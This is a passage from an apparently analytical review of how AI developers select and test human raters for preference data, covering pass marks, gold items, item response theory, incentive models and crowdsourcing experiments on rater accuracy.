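| Hao and colleagues | Value dilemmas | 50 at selection, 50 in the final exam | Experts for the final exam | Kappa of 0.75 | Repeated practice; exam retakes not reported | Not reported |

A higher pass mark doesn't necessarily mean a harder test. The 85% that Li and colleagues required on examples needing close reading could be harder to reach than a perfect score on the attention tests for Community Alignment. To judge which test was the most selective, a reader would need to see the items or know how ordinary applicants scored on them.

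The table is also not a fair sample of the industry. Three of the five projects come from Meta, and two used their raters to evaluate models or build a benchmark, not to produce training data. The records are good evidence of what these teams did, but teams that publish their procedures may also take more care with them than other teams do.

*Decoding Alignment* surveys six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It lists 24 releases, counting some close updates together, and covers ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. It concludes that developers are mostly open about the form of feedback they collect but give limited detail on how they select and train the people who provide it. It lists no documentation for one release, Gemini 2, and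 excludes Mistral AI because Mistral AI's papers barely discuss alignment.

The survey also criticises developers for not disclosing in recent work how they collect human feedback, which it says may hide the labour involved. This may be partly because developers now use more AI-generated feedback and have less human work to describe. But when a company discloses nothing about its raters, readers can't tell how many it has or how thoroughly it tests them.

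### Test scores and later work

None of the five projects reports whether raters with higher test scores did better work, so the predictive validity of their tests is unknown, as it is for OpenAI's. At least three of the projects could have compared raters' screening scores with reviews of their work. Meta's content managers approved, edited or rejected the replies that Llama 2's raters wrote, auditors graded explanations for Community Alignment, and senior reviewers spot-checked work for PLLuM. The comparison would have left out everyone who failed, but it could still have shown whether raters who barely passed made more mistakes than those who passed easily.

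Li and colleagues came closest to checking whether a screening rule improved the work that followed, though they checked a qualification and not their test. They had first admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, but they dropped the requirement after finding that these workers cost more and did not produce significantly better work. They give no figures, and a small comparison could easily miss a real difference. They report no similar comparison for the ten-item test that they kept.

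## Theory: what a score on clear items can measure

Without records that link test scores to later work, we can still calculate limits on what a test could reveal. A convenient example is a slightly simplified version of the ten-item test that Li and colleagues gave their applicants, in which each item has two options and a candidate must answer at least nine correctly to pass.

### Luck on a short test

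If a candidate matches the stored answer with probability *p* on every item, and one answer has no bearing on the next, the chance of passing is the chance of exactly nine right plus the chance of ten:

P(pass) = 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The factor of 10 is there because the one wrong answer can fall on any of the ten items. For someone who guesses, *p* is 0.5 and all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely. Eleven of those patterns pass, so a guesser passes about 1.1% of the time. For a candidate who agrees with the researchers on 80% of such items, the sum is 0.268 + 0.107, a pass rate of about 38%. The table also covers other candidates and a 40-item test with the same 90% pass mark.

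| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing: 9 of 10 | Chance of passing: 36 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.1% | Under 0.001% |
| 70% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 38% | 8% |
| 90% | 74% | 63% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |

Ten items are enough to screen out nearly all guessers, but not to reliably separate stronger applicants from weaker ones. If 100 applicants have a true rate of 90% and 900 have a true rate of 70%, about 74 of the stronger applicants and 134 of the weaker ones pass, so nearly two-thirds of the people hired are from the weaker group. With 40 items, about 63 of the stronger applicants pass and only two or three of the weaker ones.

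Retakes also help guessers, since someone who can take ten fresh versions of the ten-item test has about a 10% chance of passing at least one by guessing.

### How many gold items are enough

A measured score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rater's true rate and *n* is the number of items. If *p* is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points with ten items and 6 with forty. Halving the error takes four times as many items, and each gold item given to a working rater takes time that could have gone to an ordinary item.

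The standard treatment of this trade-off is by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They consider workers who estimate quantities such as prices, and who each answer ℓ questions, *k* of which have known answers. In their simplest model, each worker has a personal bias, such as a habit of guessing too low, plus random error. The developer estimates the bias from the *k* known answers and subtracts it from the rest. If *r* workers answer each ordinary question and the random error has variance σ², the average squared error of the combined estimate is

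(σ²/*r*)(1 + 1/*k*)

With one known answer, the error is twice what it would be if the developer knew every bias exactly, but with ten it is only 10% larger. Adding more known answers after that helps little and reduces *r*, the number of people answering each ordinary question. The best number of known answers, *k*, is roughly √ℓ; for ℓ = 100, the exact formula gives nine. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best *k* rises to about √(3ℓ), or roughly 17 for ℓ = 100.

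A developer can use fewer questions with known answers by also scoring workers on the ordinary questions, based on how much they agree with one another. But this method depends heavily on having the right model of how workers answer. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the best share of questions with known answers rose to almost half.

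They also tried the models on real estimates. In one dataset, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. Comparing their guesses with a handful of known prices could reveal this shared error, but measuring how much the students agreed could not. The same applies when chatbot raters all approve a fluent wrong answer.

The square-root result should not be used to set the length of a screening test, although Hettiachchi and colleagues repeat it as a general rule of thumb for crowdsourcing. It applies to price guesses, which show how far off a worker is and in which direction, whereas a choice between two replies is only right or wrong. Following the rule also minimises error in the combined answers, which is a different goal from deciding whom to hire.

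*Cheaper and Better* (2015) is closer to the hiring problem. It simulates 31 workers labelling 1,000 two-option items, with ten control questions for each worker. Selection improved with more control questions because the estimates of each worker's reliability became less noisy. The best method penalised workers whose estimates were uncertain. It always chose fewer than ten workers and outperformed a method that used the whole budget on the highest-scoring workers. But the simulated workers were only slightly better than chance on average, so choosing well may help more there than among people who can already do the job.

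All these calculations treat a test as a sample of the work. Forty items like the knife threat would measure precisely how often a rater recognises such threats, but the score could still be useless for telling good raters apart.

### The ceiling effect

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and university exams, deals with this problem by placing people and items on the same scale. Its simplest version, often called the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

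P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A rater whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Each one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the item. For example, two raters with abilities of 1 and 2 could each be given either 20 clear items of difficulty −3 or 20 hard items of difficulty 1.5.

| Test of 20 items | Expected score, ability 1 | Expected score, ability 2 |
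|---|---|---|
| Clear (difficulty −3) | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| Hard (difficulty 1.5) | 7.6 | 12.4 |

On the clear test, the better rater scores higher only about 27% of the time. The two tie 64% of the time, and the other 9% of the time the weaker rater scores higher because the better one made a mistake. On the hard test, the better rater scores higher about 92% of the time.

On the clear test, the weaker rater gets a perfect score 70% of the time and the better one 87%. A perfect score can't place a rater on the scale, because the ability that best fits it is infinite, as Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual guide to item response theory*. The developer learns that the rater is well above the level of the items, but not how far above.

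In the theory, information is an exact measure of how much an item reveals about a rater's ability. Baker and Kim (2017), in *The Information Function*, give R. A. Fisher's definition of information as the reciprocal of the variance with which one can estimate a quantity. In the Rasch model, an item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater answers correctly, so it depends only on how close the item's difficulty is to the rater's ability. For a rater of ability 1.5, a hard item of difficulty 1.5 gives the maximum information, 0.25. A clear item of difficulty −3 gives about 0.011, so it would take about 23 clear items to give as much information about this rater as one hard item.

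The information from each item adds up over a test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. Twenty hard items give a standard error of about 0.45 for this rater, small enough to detect a one-step difference on the scale. Twenty clear items give about 2.1, more than twice the difference the developer is looking for. It would take about 460 clear items to match the precision of the hard test.

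The simple Rasch model doesn't quite fit a choice between two replies, because it predicts that the weaker rater will score 7.6 out of 20, which is worse than chance. Partchev describes a version with a floor for guessing. With the floor at 50%, the two raters' expected scores on the hard test are 13.8 and 16.2. Lucky guesses make every item less informative, especially the hard ones, but one hard item still gives about as much information as 15 clear ones. Guessing also shifts the most informative difficulty to a little below the rater's ability, so a test made up only of items that baffle people would also be a poor choice.

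Both figures depend on the assumption that clear and hard items draw on the same ability. If spotting a threat and knowing about medicines are separate abilities, testing raters on threats will not show which of them know about medicines, however many items are used, and the ratio of 23 to 1 greatly overstates the value of clear items.

Clear items are still informative about people whose ability is close to the items' difficulty, such as a candidate who has misunderstood the instructions or can barely read the language. They can also detect a capable rater who isn't trying, a case the Rasch model leaves out.

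### When clear items do predict hard ones

Partchev objects to treating guessing as a property of an item, since it is people who guess. He suggests a mixture in which a person sometimes answers from ability and sometimes picks at random. A simple version for two-option items has a rater who judges an item properly with probability *e*, for effort, and otherwise tosses a coin. If *a* is the rater's accuracy when judging properly,

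accuracy = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × 0.5

The table uses invented values of *a* for clear and hard items. The last row shows the reply about paracetamol and the cold drink, which only one attentive rater in ten judged correctly.

| Item | Full effort (*e* = 1) | Half effort (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 74% |
| Hard | 65% | 57.5% |
| Dosing error | 10% | 30% |

The first two rows are the best case for screening with clear items. If raters differ only in effort, a rater's score on clear items exactly predicts their accuracy on hard ones, except for chance variation. For example, a rater whose true accuracy on clear items is 86% is judging properly three-quarters of the time, and will therefore get about 61% of the hard items right.

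Clear items are also much better than hard ones at measuring effort. On 20 clear items with a pass mark of 17, a careful rater almost always passes and a rater at half effort passes about 20% of the time. On 20 hard items, a careful rater scores 13 on average. A pass mark of 13 would reject about 40% of careful raters and pass about a third of those at half effort.

In the last row, though, careless raters are more accurate than careful ones. Careful raters without medical knowledge usually miss the error in the reply, while careless raters, who guess at random, catch it half the time. Removing raters who did badly on clear items would therefore lower accuracy on items like this one. More generally, on items that mislead most attentive people, a good score on clear items can predict lower accuracy. This doesn't justify hiring careless raters, because their guessing lowers accuracy on all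 the other items.

Suppose two careful raters each get 98% of clear items right, but one gets 65% of hard items right and the other gets 85%. Their scores on a test of clear items will differ only by luck, however long the test is. Scores on clear items predict accuracy on hard items well if raters differ mainly in carelessness, but hardly at all if they differ mainly in skill.

A test with only hard items can't separate effort from skill. A careful rater of ordinary skill gets 65%, but so does the more skilled rater if they judge properly only 43% of the time. Adding clear items would distinguish them, because the first rater would get 98% of those right and the second only about 71%. With both kinds, a developer could estimate effort from the clear items and then skill from the hard ones.

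All this depends on carelessness affecting every item equally, which is doubtful. Someone skimming will probably still notice a knife. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on golden questions, use the coin-toss model but also offer an alternative in which low effort shrinks the difference a rater perceives between two replies:

P(choose A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

Here *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the true qualities of the replies and θ is the rater's commitment, from 0 to 1. If full commitment gives 98% on clear items and 65% on hard ones, a commitment of one half gives about 88% and 58%. The loss on hard items is the same as before, but the loss on clear items is only half what it was. This rater would pass the 20-item clear test about 77% of the time, compared with 20% for the one who tossed coins.

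Effort can also change from item to item. Partchev notes that people have most reason to guess when an item is too difficult for them, and paid raters have most reason to skim when a reply is long. A rater who judges every short threat properly but guesses at half the long medical answers would appear fully attentive on a test made up of clear items.

### Raters who aim for the pass mark

So far effort has been treated as a fixed trait, but a rater who knows how the developer sets pay can choose how hard to work. Liu and colleagues study this choice with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. The developer first announces a base wage, a bonus and a test. The rater then chooses a level of effort, θ, which the developer never sees.

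The company estimates θ as the value that makes the rater's answers to *n* golden questions most probable. If the estimate reaches the pass mark, the rater gets the bonus. Each increase in effort is more tiring than the last, and the rater weighs this against the better chance of a bonus.

When there are few golden questions, a careful rater can still fail by bad luck, so they have a reason to stay well above the pass mark. As the number of questions grows, the estimate of a rater's accuracy becomes precise, and anyone comfortably above the mark is almost certain to pass. They then gain nothing from extra effort and can ease off until they are just above the mark, where the risk of failing starts to matter.

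The simplest case in the paper shows this in a formula. Each golden question gives a score that varies around the rater's effort with a standard deviation of 1. If τ is the pass mark and *W* the value of the bonus, a small increase in effort raises the rater's expected reward at the rate

*W* × √(*n*/2π) × exp(−*n*(θ − τ)²/2)

This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it grows taller and narrower as *n* rises. The rater stops adding effort once the curve falls so low that a little more isn't worth it. That point lies above the pass mark, by a distance that shrinks roughly as √(log *n*/*n*). The table applies the formula to an invented rater for whom avoiding one more unit of effort is worth as much as 40% of the bonus. The last column shows the rater's chance of failing if they kept up the effort they chose for 25 questions.

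| Golden questions | Effort above the pass mark | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if effort had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

The main theorem covers a much wider range of tests. A company can set the pass mark and bonus so that raters choose exactly the effort it wants, but some of them will still lose the bonus by bad luck. The paper shows that the chance of such an undeserved failure shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions, and that no bonus test of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. Using four times as many golden questions cuts the chance to a little under half. If raters' effort stayed the same whatever the test, the chance would fall exponentially, as it does in the last column.

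In the model, raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them more for a job in which they can work carefully and still lose the bonus through bad luck. The company therefore gets less than it would if it could see effort directly, and this gap shrinks at the same slow rate.

Paying a little for each correct answer to a golden question, with no pass mark, would do better on this measure. Under that scheme, using four times as many questions would cut the shortfall to about a quarter. But Liu and colleagues point out that it gives the company less control over how much effort raters choose. With a pass mark, the company can expect performance slightly above that mark. A developer who sets a lenient pass mark to catch only the worst raters may therefore find that good raters lower their effort until they perform close to it.

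The theorem applies better to paid work with hidden gold items and bonuses than to a qualification test. A candidate can work hard to pass the test and then put in less effort on the job if there is no later test. The theorem also assumes that raters put the same effort into gold items as into everything else, which fails if they can recognize the gold items. The paper's experiment with 90 raters compares gold items that are easier to identify with ones that are harder to identify.

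In the model, the hidden quantity is effort, and more effort brings a rater's answers closer to those the company wants. The model has no separate term for skill, so even with unlimited golden questions, the company would learn only how hard a rater works. It could still have hired someone who works hard but misses every dosing error.

### Certain answers and easy answers

Liu and colleagues' requirement that answers be certain also follows from their model, which describes all raters with one formula. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that raters may legitimately prefer different replies. When they do, their differences in taste are mistaken for a lack of effort under that formula. The paper's examples of unsuitable questions include a pair of replies about the history of the bed, both competent and covering much the same ground.

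A hard item can serve as gold if its answer is certain. An answer can be certain because nearly everyone gives it, or because somebody has checked it. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 20 February to 5 March 2028. Reply A says 14, and reply B says 13 and sets out the sum neatly. Many raters will forget that 2028 is a leap year and choose B, but anyone with a calendar can confirm that A is right.

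Mathematics and programming offer many items of this kind. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes preference data assembled by people and AI models, reports that people without specialist knowledge could not easily judge some pairs. AI models with tools for checking facts and calculations judged such pairs far more efficiently. People who labelled without this help did worse than people who had it, particularly on objective tasks. The same tools could supply verified answers for hard gold items, but no tool can settle the many pairs that the project found to be ambiguous or dependent on context.

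The principal-agent model requires an item to have a verified answer, and raters must be more likely to choose that answer when they try harder. The calendar item meets the second condition because a careful rater can look up the year. On the paracetamol item, a rater who doesn't know what is in the drink is more likely to choose wrongly when being careful. If the company used that item to score effort, bonuses among such raters would tend to go to the less careful ones.

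The developer could fix the item by printing the drink's ingredients and the daily limit below the reply. A rater would then have to read the list, notice that paracetamol appears in both products and add up the doses. Some raters would still miss the problem, but effort would now help. The fixed item measures careful checking, however. A developer who needs raters with medical knowledge would have to leave the list out and treat the result as a measure of skill.

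With item response theory, a test developer can choose hard items without guessing how raters will do on them. The developer first gives the items to a trial group and estimates their difficulty from the answers. An item can be useful even if most people get it wrong, as long as better raters get it right more often. Partchev would never use an item that more able people are less likely to get right. If pharmacists do well on the dosing question and other careful raters do badly, the question is good for finding people with a pharmacist's knowledge but bad for measuring general diligence.

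### Choosing gold items by a reward model's confidence

Gold sets tended to drift towards easy items even before anyone used a reward model to choose them. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on writing image captions in a particular style, describes building a gold set on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. The team started with items it considered clear examples, revised or removed those that workers consistently got wrong, and added items on which all three annotators had agreed. Workers had to score at least 70% on the resulting set. Revising or removing the items that workers missed makes sense because the stored answers may be wrong, but it can also remove hard items whose stored answers are right. Adding items on which all annotators agreed brings in mostly clear ones.

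Liu and colleagues automate the choice. For each pair of replies, a reward model estimates the probability *p* that a rater would prefer the first, and the procedure gives the pair a certainty of

*c* = 2 × |*p* − ½|

The pairs with the highest certainty, *c*, become candidates for the gold set. *c* is 0.9 if the model predicts that 95 out of 100 raters will choose the same reply, and zero if it predicts an even split.

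A reward model learns *p* from raters' choices, so a high value of *c* mostly means that the model predicts raters will agree, as they do on clear items. The two golden questions in the paper's experiment had estimated probabilities above 0.9999. Taken literally, that means fewer than one rater in 10,000 would choose the other reply. The calendar item might split raters evenly, and a reward model trained on such raters' choices would give it a certainty near zero. The procedure would then discard it along with the pair of essays about beds, even though only the calendar item has a verified answer.

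Items that fool most people cause a different problem. If nine raters in ten prefer the dangerous advice about the cold drink, an accurate forecast of their choice picks the wrong reply with a certainty of 0.8. The human experts who filter the candidates might catch the mistake. They could then correct the stored answer and keep the item, which would be one of the most useful hard items in the set. Throwing it out would make the set a little easier.

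As evidence that its chosen pairs are unambiguous, the paper compares the reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets. Among the 10% of pairs with the highest certainty, the two matched more than 90% of the time in most datasets, and two other reward models gave similar results. This shows that the model can find pairs on which it agrees with the existing labels, but it can't show that the labels are right. The labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, which removed many of the pairs that were harder to judge.

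The procedure also partly conflicts with the paper's other requirement, that golden questions should have the same format and distribution as the ordinary work. The selected pairs look like ordinary ones because they come from the same dataset, but they are the most certain pairs in it, so a rater's accuracy on them may be well above their accuracy on the rest.

The bias towards easy items is only a tendency. A reward model trained on answers checked with software could assign high confidence to code that most raters would misjudge. A developer could also look for hard gold items among the pairs with low certainty, send those pairs to specialists or checking tools, and keep the ones with a provable answer. Most of the pairs might turn out to be matters of taste, and someone would still have to pay the specialists to read them all.

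## Experiments: does passing a test predict accuracy on harder work?

A developer can't determine from theory alone whether real raters differ mainly in effort or in skill. This requires an experiment in which tested and untested people do the same work, with answers that are already known. Such experiments are rare, and one using pictures of cows varies difficulty most directly.

### Easy and difficult tests for labelling cattle images

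In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Morinaga, Saito and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk to label images from cameras on livestock farms. In the easy task, workers said whether they could see a balloon-like object (part of the membranes around an unborn calf) near a cow's rear. In the difficult task, they said whether one cow was mounting another. If not, they chose one of four other labels based on how many cows the image showed and whether anything hid part of them.

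Each task had its own qualification test. The easy test had ten images, five of them with a balloon, and a pass mark of eight. The difficult test had seven images and a pass mark of five. Some workers took the easy test, some took the difficult one and some took neither. A fourth group held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" badge, which Li and colleagues had stopped requiring. Workers from all four groups did each task, so the results show how well a test screens workers for a task it doesn't resemble.

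| Raters | Accuracy, easy task | Raters (answers each) | Accuracy, difficult task | Raters (answers each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 194 (31) | 64.5% | 40 (81) |
| Passed easy test | 93.2% | 26 (231) | 71.7% | 17 (191) |
| Passed difficult test | 96.4% | 16 (375) | 76.1% | 19 (171) |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 24 (250) | 52.8% | 26 (125) |

The answers each rater gave are averages, worked out from the three answers that the researchers collected for every image.

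The easy test raised accuracy on the difficult task by about seven points, and the difficult test raised it by nearly twelve. So a test of fairly clear items predicted some of what a harder test could predict, at least when both tests and the task involved looking at cattle.

Testing improved accuracy by more percentage points on the difficult task than on the easy one, which fits Morinaga and colleagues' suggestion that testing helps more when the work is difficult. But it did not remove a larger share of the errors on the difficult task. The easy test cut errors by about a fifth on both tasks, and the difficult test cut them by about 59% on the easy task and 33% on the difficult one.

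### Diligence, or something else

The difficult test chose better raters than the easy test even for spotting balloons, the task the easy test covered. Morinaga and colleagues infer that a qualification test may partly measure something general, such as how diligently people answer, and not just skill at a particular task.

The number of possible answers may explain why this result appears to conflict with the effort model, in which clear items detect carelessness better than hard ones. In an example with invented accuracy figures, a rater guesses on half the images and is otherwise right 98% of the time on the easy test and 80% of the time on the difficult one. If the easy test has two possible answers per image and the difficult one has five, this rater passes the easy test about half the time and the difficult one only about 23% of the time. A fully attentive rater passes the easy test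 almost always and the difficult one about 85% of the time. A difficult test could therefore be the better check on diligence simply because guesses are rarely correct.

Passing the difficult test may reflect diligence, but it may also reflect good eyesight, a good grasp of written English or unusual patience with a task about cattle. The workers who passed also had to follow an invitation link to the main task, and keener people were probably more likely to come back.

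Practice could matter too. On the easy task, untested raters gave an average of 31 answers each, while those who had passed the difficult test gave 375, and raters may well improve as they see more cows. But practice can't explain everything, because on the difficult task the badge holders gave more answers each than the untested raters and did worse.

The badge holders scored 52.8% on the difficult task, only about 10 points above the 43% a rater would have scored by giving every image the most common label. They may have been careful people who never learned what the five labels meant. The workers who took the difficult test had already practised using those labels, which may explain some of the benefit of testing.

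### How far the cattle results can be trusted

The accuracy figures are for pooled labels. For each image, Morinaga and colleagues combined three answers in a vote that gave more weight to raters with higher estimated reliability. A statistical method estimated each rater's reliability from their answers, so it had much less data when the average rater gave 31 answers. Part of the tested groups' advantage could therefore come from better weighting.

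Pooling also hides how accurate individual raters were. If three raters made independent mistakes and the majority answer was used, a pooled accuracy of 91.3% would mean that each rater was right about 82% of the time. Answering "No" to every image in the easy task would have scored 81.4%, because 1,628 of the 2,000 images had no balloon. However, anyone who always answered "No" would have failed the easy test, because half its images had a balloon.

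The paper reports that each screened group differed significantly from the untested one (p < 0.01). But an ordinary chi-square test on the 2,000 final labels gives p of about 0.02 for the smallest gap, 91.3% against 93.2%. A more serious problem is that such a test treats every label as independent evidence. If one careless person mislabels 200 images, those errors all come from that one person, and another round of hiring might not bring in anyone as careless.

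If individual raters' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 17 raters would differ from the average of 19 by about five points through chance alone. That is more than the 4.4-point gap between the two tests on the difficult task. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the gap of nearly twelve points between untested raters and those who passed the difficult test. The evidence that testing helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that the difficult test worked better than the easy one.

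The researchers set the correct labels themselves, and whether one cow is mounting another is a yes-or-no question. Judging a chatbot's reply is seldom so simple. People could also answer the difficult test using only the instructions and careful looking, whereas judging the paracetamol reply requires outside knowledge.

An earlier and much larger experiment, *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data* (Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, 2015), covered more kinds of judgment. It collected 68,000 answers on four tasks: estimating the number of people in a photograph, rating the sentiment of tweets, finding the word that didn't belong in a list, and judging whether a tweet was credible. Screening workers for the aptitude a task needed, and training them in how to label, produced significantly better answers than the control conditions, whether the answers were compared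 with experts' answers or with the most common answer.

These results make it less likely that the benefit of screening is limited to cattle. The tasks were still fairly easy, since workers rated even the credibility task at a median difficulty of 3 on a seven-point scale. The correct answer on that task was the one most experts chose, so a high score meant agreeing with experts on a matter of judgment. Mitra and colleagues add that untrained, unscreened workers were doing better than a few years earlier, which leaves less room for a test to improve accuracy.

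### From 200 candidates to 12 raters of summaries

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) studies a task closer to chatbot feedback. The team, a different one from the team behind Community Alignment, wanted to build a small group of Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably judge summaries written by language models. Candidates had to live in the United States, have more than 1,000 approved tasks, and have an approval rate of at least 99%.

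The qualification task began with training. Candidates read definitions and examples of six qualities, including whether a summary was grammatical, whether everything in it came from the article and whether it covered the most important points. They then explained the instructions in their own words. For the test, they read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no for each quality, 18 answers in all. The third article also contained an instructed check.

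Candidates could make at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own answers. This standard is strict, since someone who matched the researchers on 90% of such questions would pass less than half the time. Of 200 candidates, 62 failed the instructed check, another 112 made two or more mistakes, and 26 qualified.

Those 26 were then invited to a longer task, scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well each captured the important information, which took about an hour. Nineteen people started and 12 finished. Everyone who finished passed, whatever scores they had given, so this stage selected for persistence and didn't measure the soundness of anyone's judgment.

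A near-perfect score on the qualification test did not ensure careful reading later. One of the 12 workers made at most one mistake on the test. But in the longer task, an hour of work later, this worker submitted most sets of scores in less time than an average person needs to read the article.

### What the gain in agreement means

Zhang and colleagues mainly measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and allows some answers to be missing:

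α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same item, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the scores were unrelated to the items. For scores on a scale, one common version measures disagreement by the squared difference. Suppose two raters give three summaries the scores 5 and 4, 3 and 3, and 2 and 1. The average squared difference within a summary is 0.67, and the average across all pairs of the six scores is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. Perfect agreement gives 1, and scores assigned at random give about 0.

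During the qualification task, average agreement (alpha) rose from 0.25 to 0.41 when the researchers excluded everyone who had failed the instructed check, which requires no judgment.

In the later task, which used new material, raters compared a reference summary with each of four others and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one appeared in the other, and vice versa. There were 30 such sets, or 240 scores. All 12 workers accepted the task and eight finished it within a week. Their alpha was 0.534. Another 276 workers, who met the basic requirements but had taken no test, also took part. Their alpha was 0.080, barely better than random scores.

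However, the eight tested raters each completed all 30 sets, while the untested workers did about two each. Giving 240 scores allowed each tested rater time to settle on what a 3 means. Zhang and colleagues checked part of this by keeping only the untested workers who had taken long enough to read the text and had finished at least three sets. The remaining 25 agreed hardly any more than the full group had. Obvious haste and very short stints therefore don't explain the gap, though three sets is still far fewer than 30.

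Another comparison suggests that the gain didn't depend on a test about summaries. The researchers recruited eight workers through CloudResearch, a company that screens Mechanical Turk's worker pool to exclude people who give poor data (Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues, *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*). Those eight reached an alpha of 0.513, almost as high as that of the group chosen with the summary test. This fits the diligence reading of the cattle experiment, since general vetting can remove careless people but can't identify who is good at judging summaries.

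High agreement was also a poor sign of expertise. Three researchers in language generation who had no part in the study also did the hour-long scoring task, and they agreed with one another less than the 12 tested workers did (alpha of 0.201, compared with 0.396). This may be because the researchers had more developed views about which points in an article matter.

### Why the raters' accuracy remains unknown

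To check correctness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions from the later task and compared the raters' median scores with those of a group of experts. They used Spearman's coefficient, which measures how similarly two groups rank items. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if reversed and 0 if unrelated. The coefficient for the tested raters was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65.

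The interval around this near-zero estimate is compatible with a fairly strong positive relation between the raters' scores and the experts' scores, with no relation, and with raters who tended to rank summaries the wrong way round. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that the scores were unrelated. Correlation also doesn't measure how often raters gave the correct score, since raters who scored every summary exactly one point too low would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

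Fifty independent questions with a coefficient of 0.03 should give an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, but the published interval is as wide as ten questions would give. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its Appendix A.7 describes the sample as 50 sets drawn from 30, so some sets came up more than once, and a few questions concern the same two summaries in opposite directions. Because of this overlap, the 50 questions provide somewhat less information than 50 independent ones would, but probably more than ten would.

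Appendix A.7 also lists the median scores for all 50 questions, but they don't reproduce the published coefficient. Recomputing the rank correlation from these scores gives about 0.33 between the tested raters and the experts, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.55 if the questions are treated as independent. The same calculation for GPT-4, which scored the same questions, gives a result close to its published value of 0.83. The raters' scores may therefore have tracked the experts' weakly, but more closely than the published coefficient suggests.

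Some individual answers are hard to defend. One reference summary says that few chief executives avoid the press, and the summary under comparison says only that Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight. The experts gave 1, the lowest score, when asked how much of the second text appeared in the first. The median was 5 among both the tested raters and the CloudResearch group. Two other summaries, about a flooded road in Oxford, differed only in saying "due to" or "because of", yet the tested raters' median was 2.5 for one and 5 for the other. Neither question needs special knowledge. The raters may have been careless or misunderstood the scale, or someone may have matched scores to the wrong summaries when compiling the data.

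The experts weren't a perfect standard either, with an alpha of 0.52 among themselves. But their disagreement can't fully explain the low correlation, because GPT-4 matched them well. GPT-4 worked from nearly the same instructions as the human raters, with small changes to make it return a score (Appendix A.8).

Even a precise correlation would not have shown whether the test improved correctness, because the researchers didn't compare the full untested group with the experts. The closest comparison used a subset of untested workers chosen afterwards by MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from everyone's answers. That subset's correlation with the experts was 0.10, with an equally wide interval. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure doesn't guarantee correct answers and recommend adding a separate check for correctness.

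### Later evidence on AI-written text

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have linked raters' test scores to their accuracy on code, medical answers or long factual replies, although medical journals may contain one. The closest recent evidence is in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). *LLMs as Span Annotators* asked people to find mistakes in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Raters marked the faulty words and said what was wrong, for example that a forecast contradicted the wind measurements.

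Candidates read a detailed tutorial and then marked five texts that the researchers had already annotated. To pass, they needed an F₁ score above 0.5. F₁ combines precision, the share of a candidate's markings that match the researchers', with recall, the share of the researchers' markings that the candidate found. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed, and 45 of them then annotated 1,200 texts.

These raters had passed a selective test with a tutorial, but the researchers later examined 108 of their markings and judged only 49 (about 45%) fully correct. Four were partly correct, 17 had the wrong type of error, 31 were simply wrong and seven were impossible to decide.

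This doesn't mean that the test failed, since Kasner and colleagues had no untested group for comparison, and untested raters might have done much worse. The sample contained only errors that raters had marked, so it can't show how many real errors they missed. The task also had no undisputed answers. When the researchers annotated 12 texts independently, their average F₁ with one another was 0.444, below the score candidates needed to pass.

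That comparison suggests why test performance might not carry over. The researchers picked the five test texts by hand from those 12 and may have picked clearer ones. Also, when 230 people take a five-text test, some of the 50 highest scorers will have done well partly by luck.

Raters who pass the same test can also differ widely in accuracy afterwards. *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) describes 145 people who passed a test and then marked disease names in medical research abstracts. Their average F score against the correct markings was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.130. The standard deviation was 0.078 among those who did more than ten abstracts, so some of the spread came from people who had done too little work to measure well. A pass or fail result doesn't show the remaining variation.

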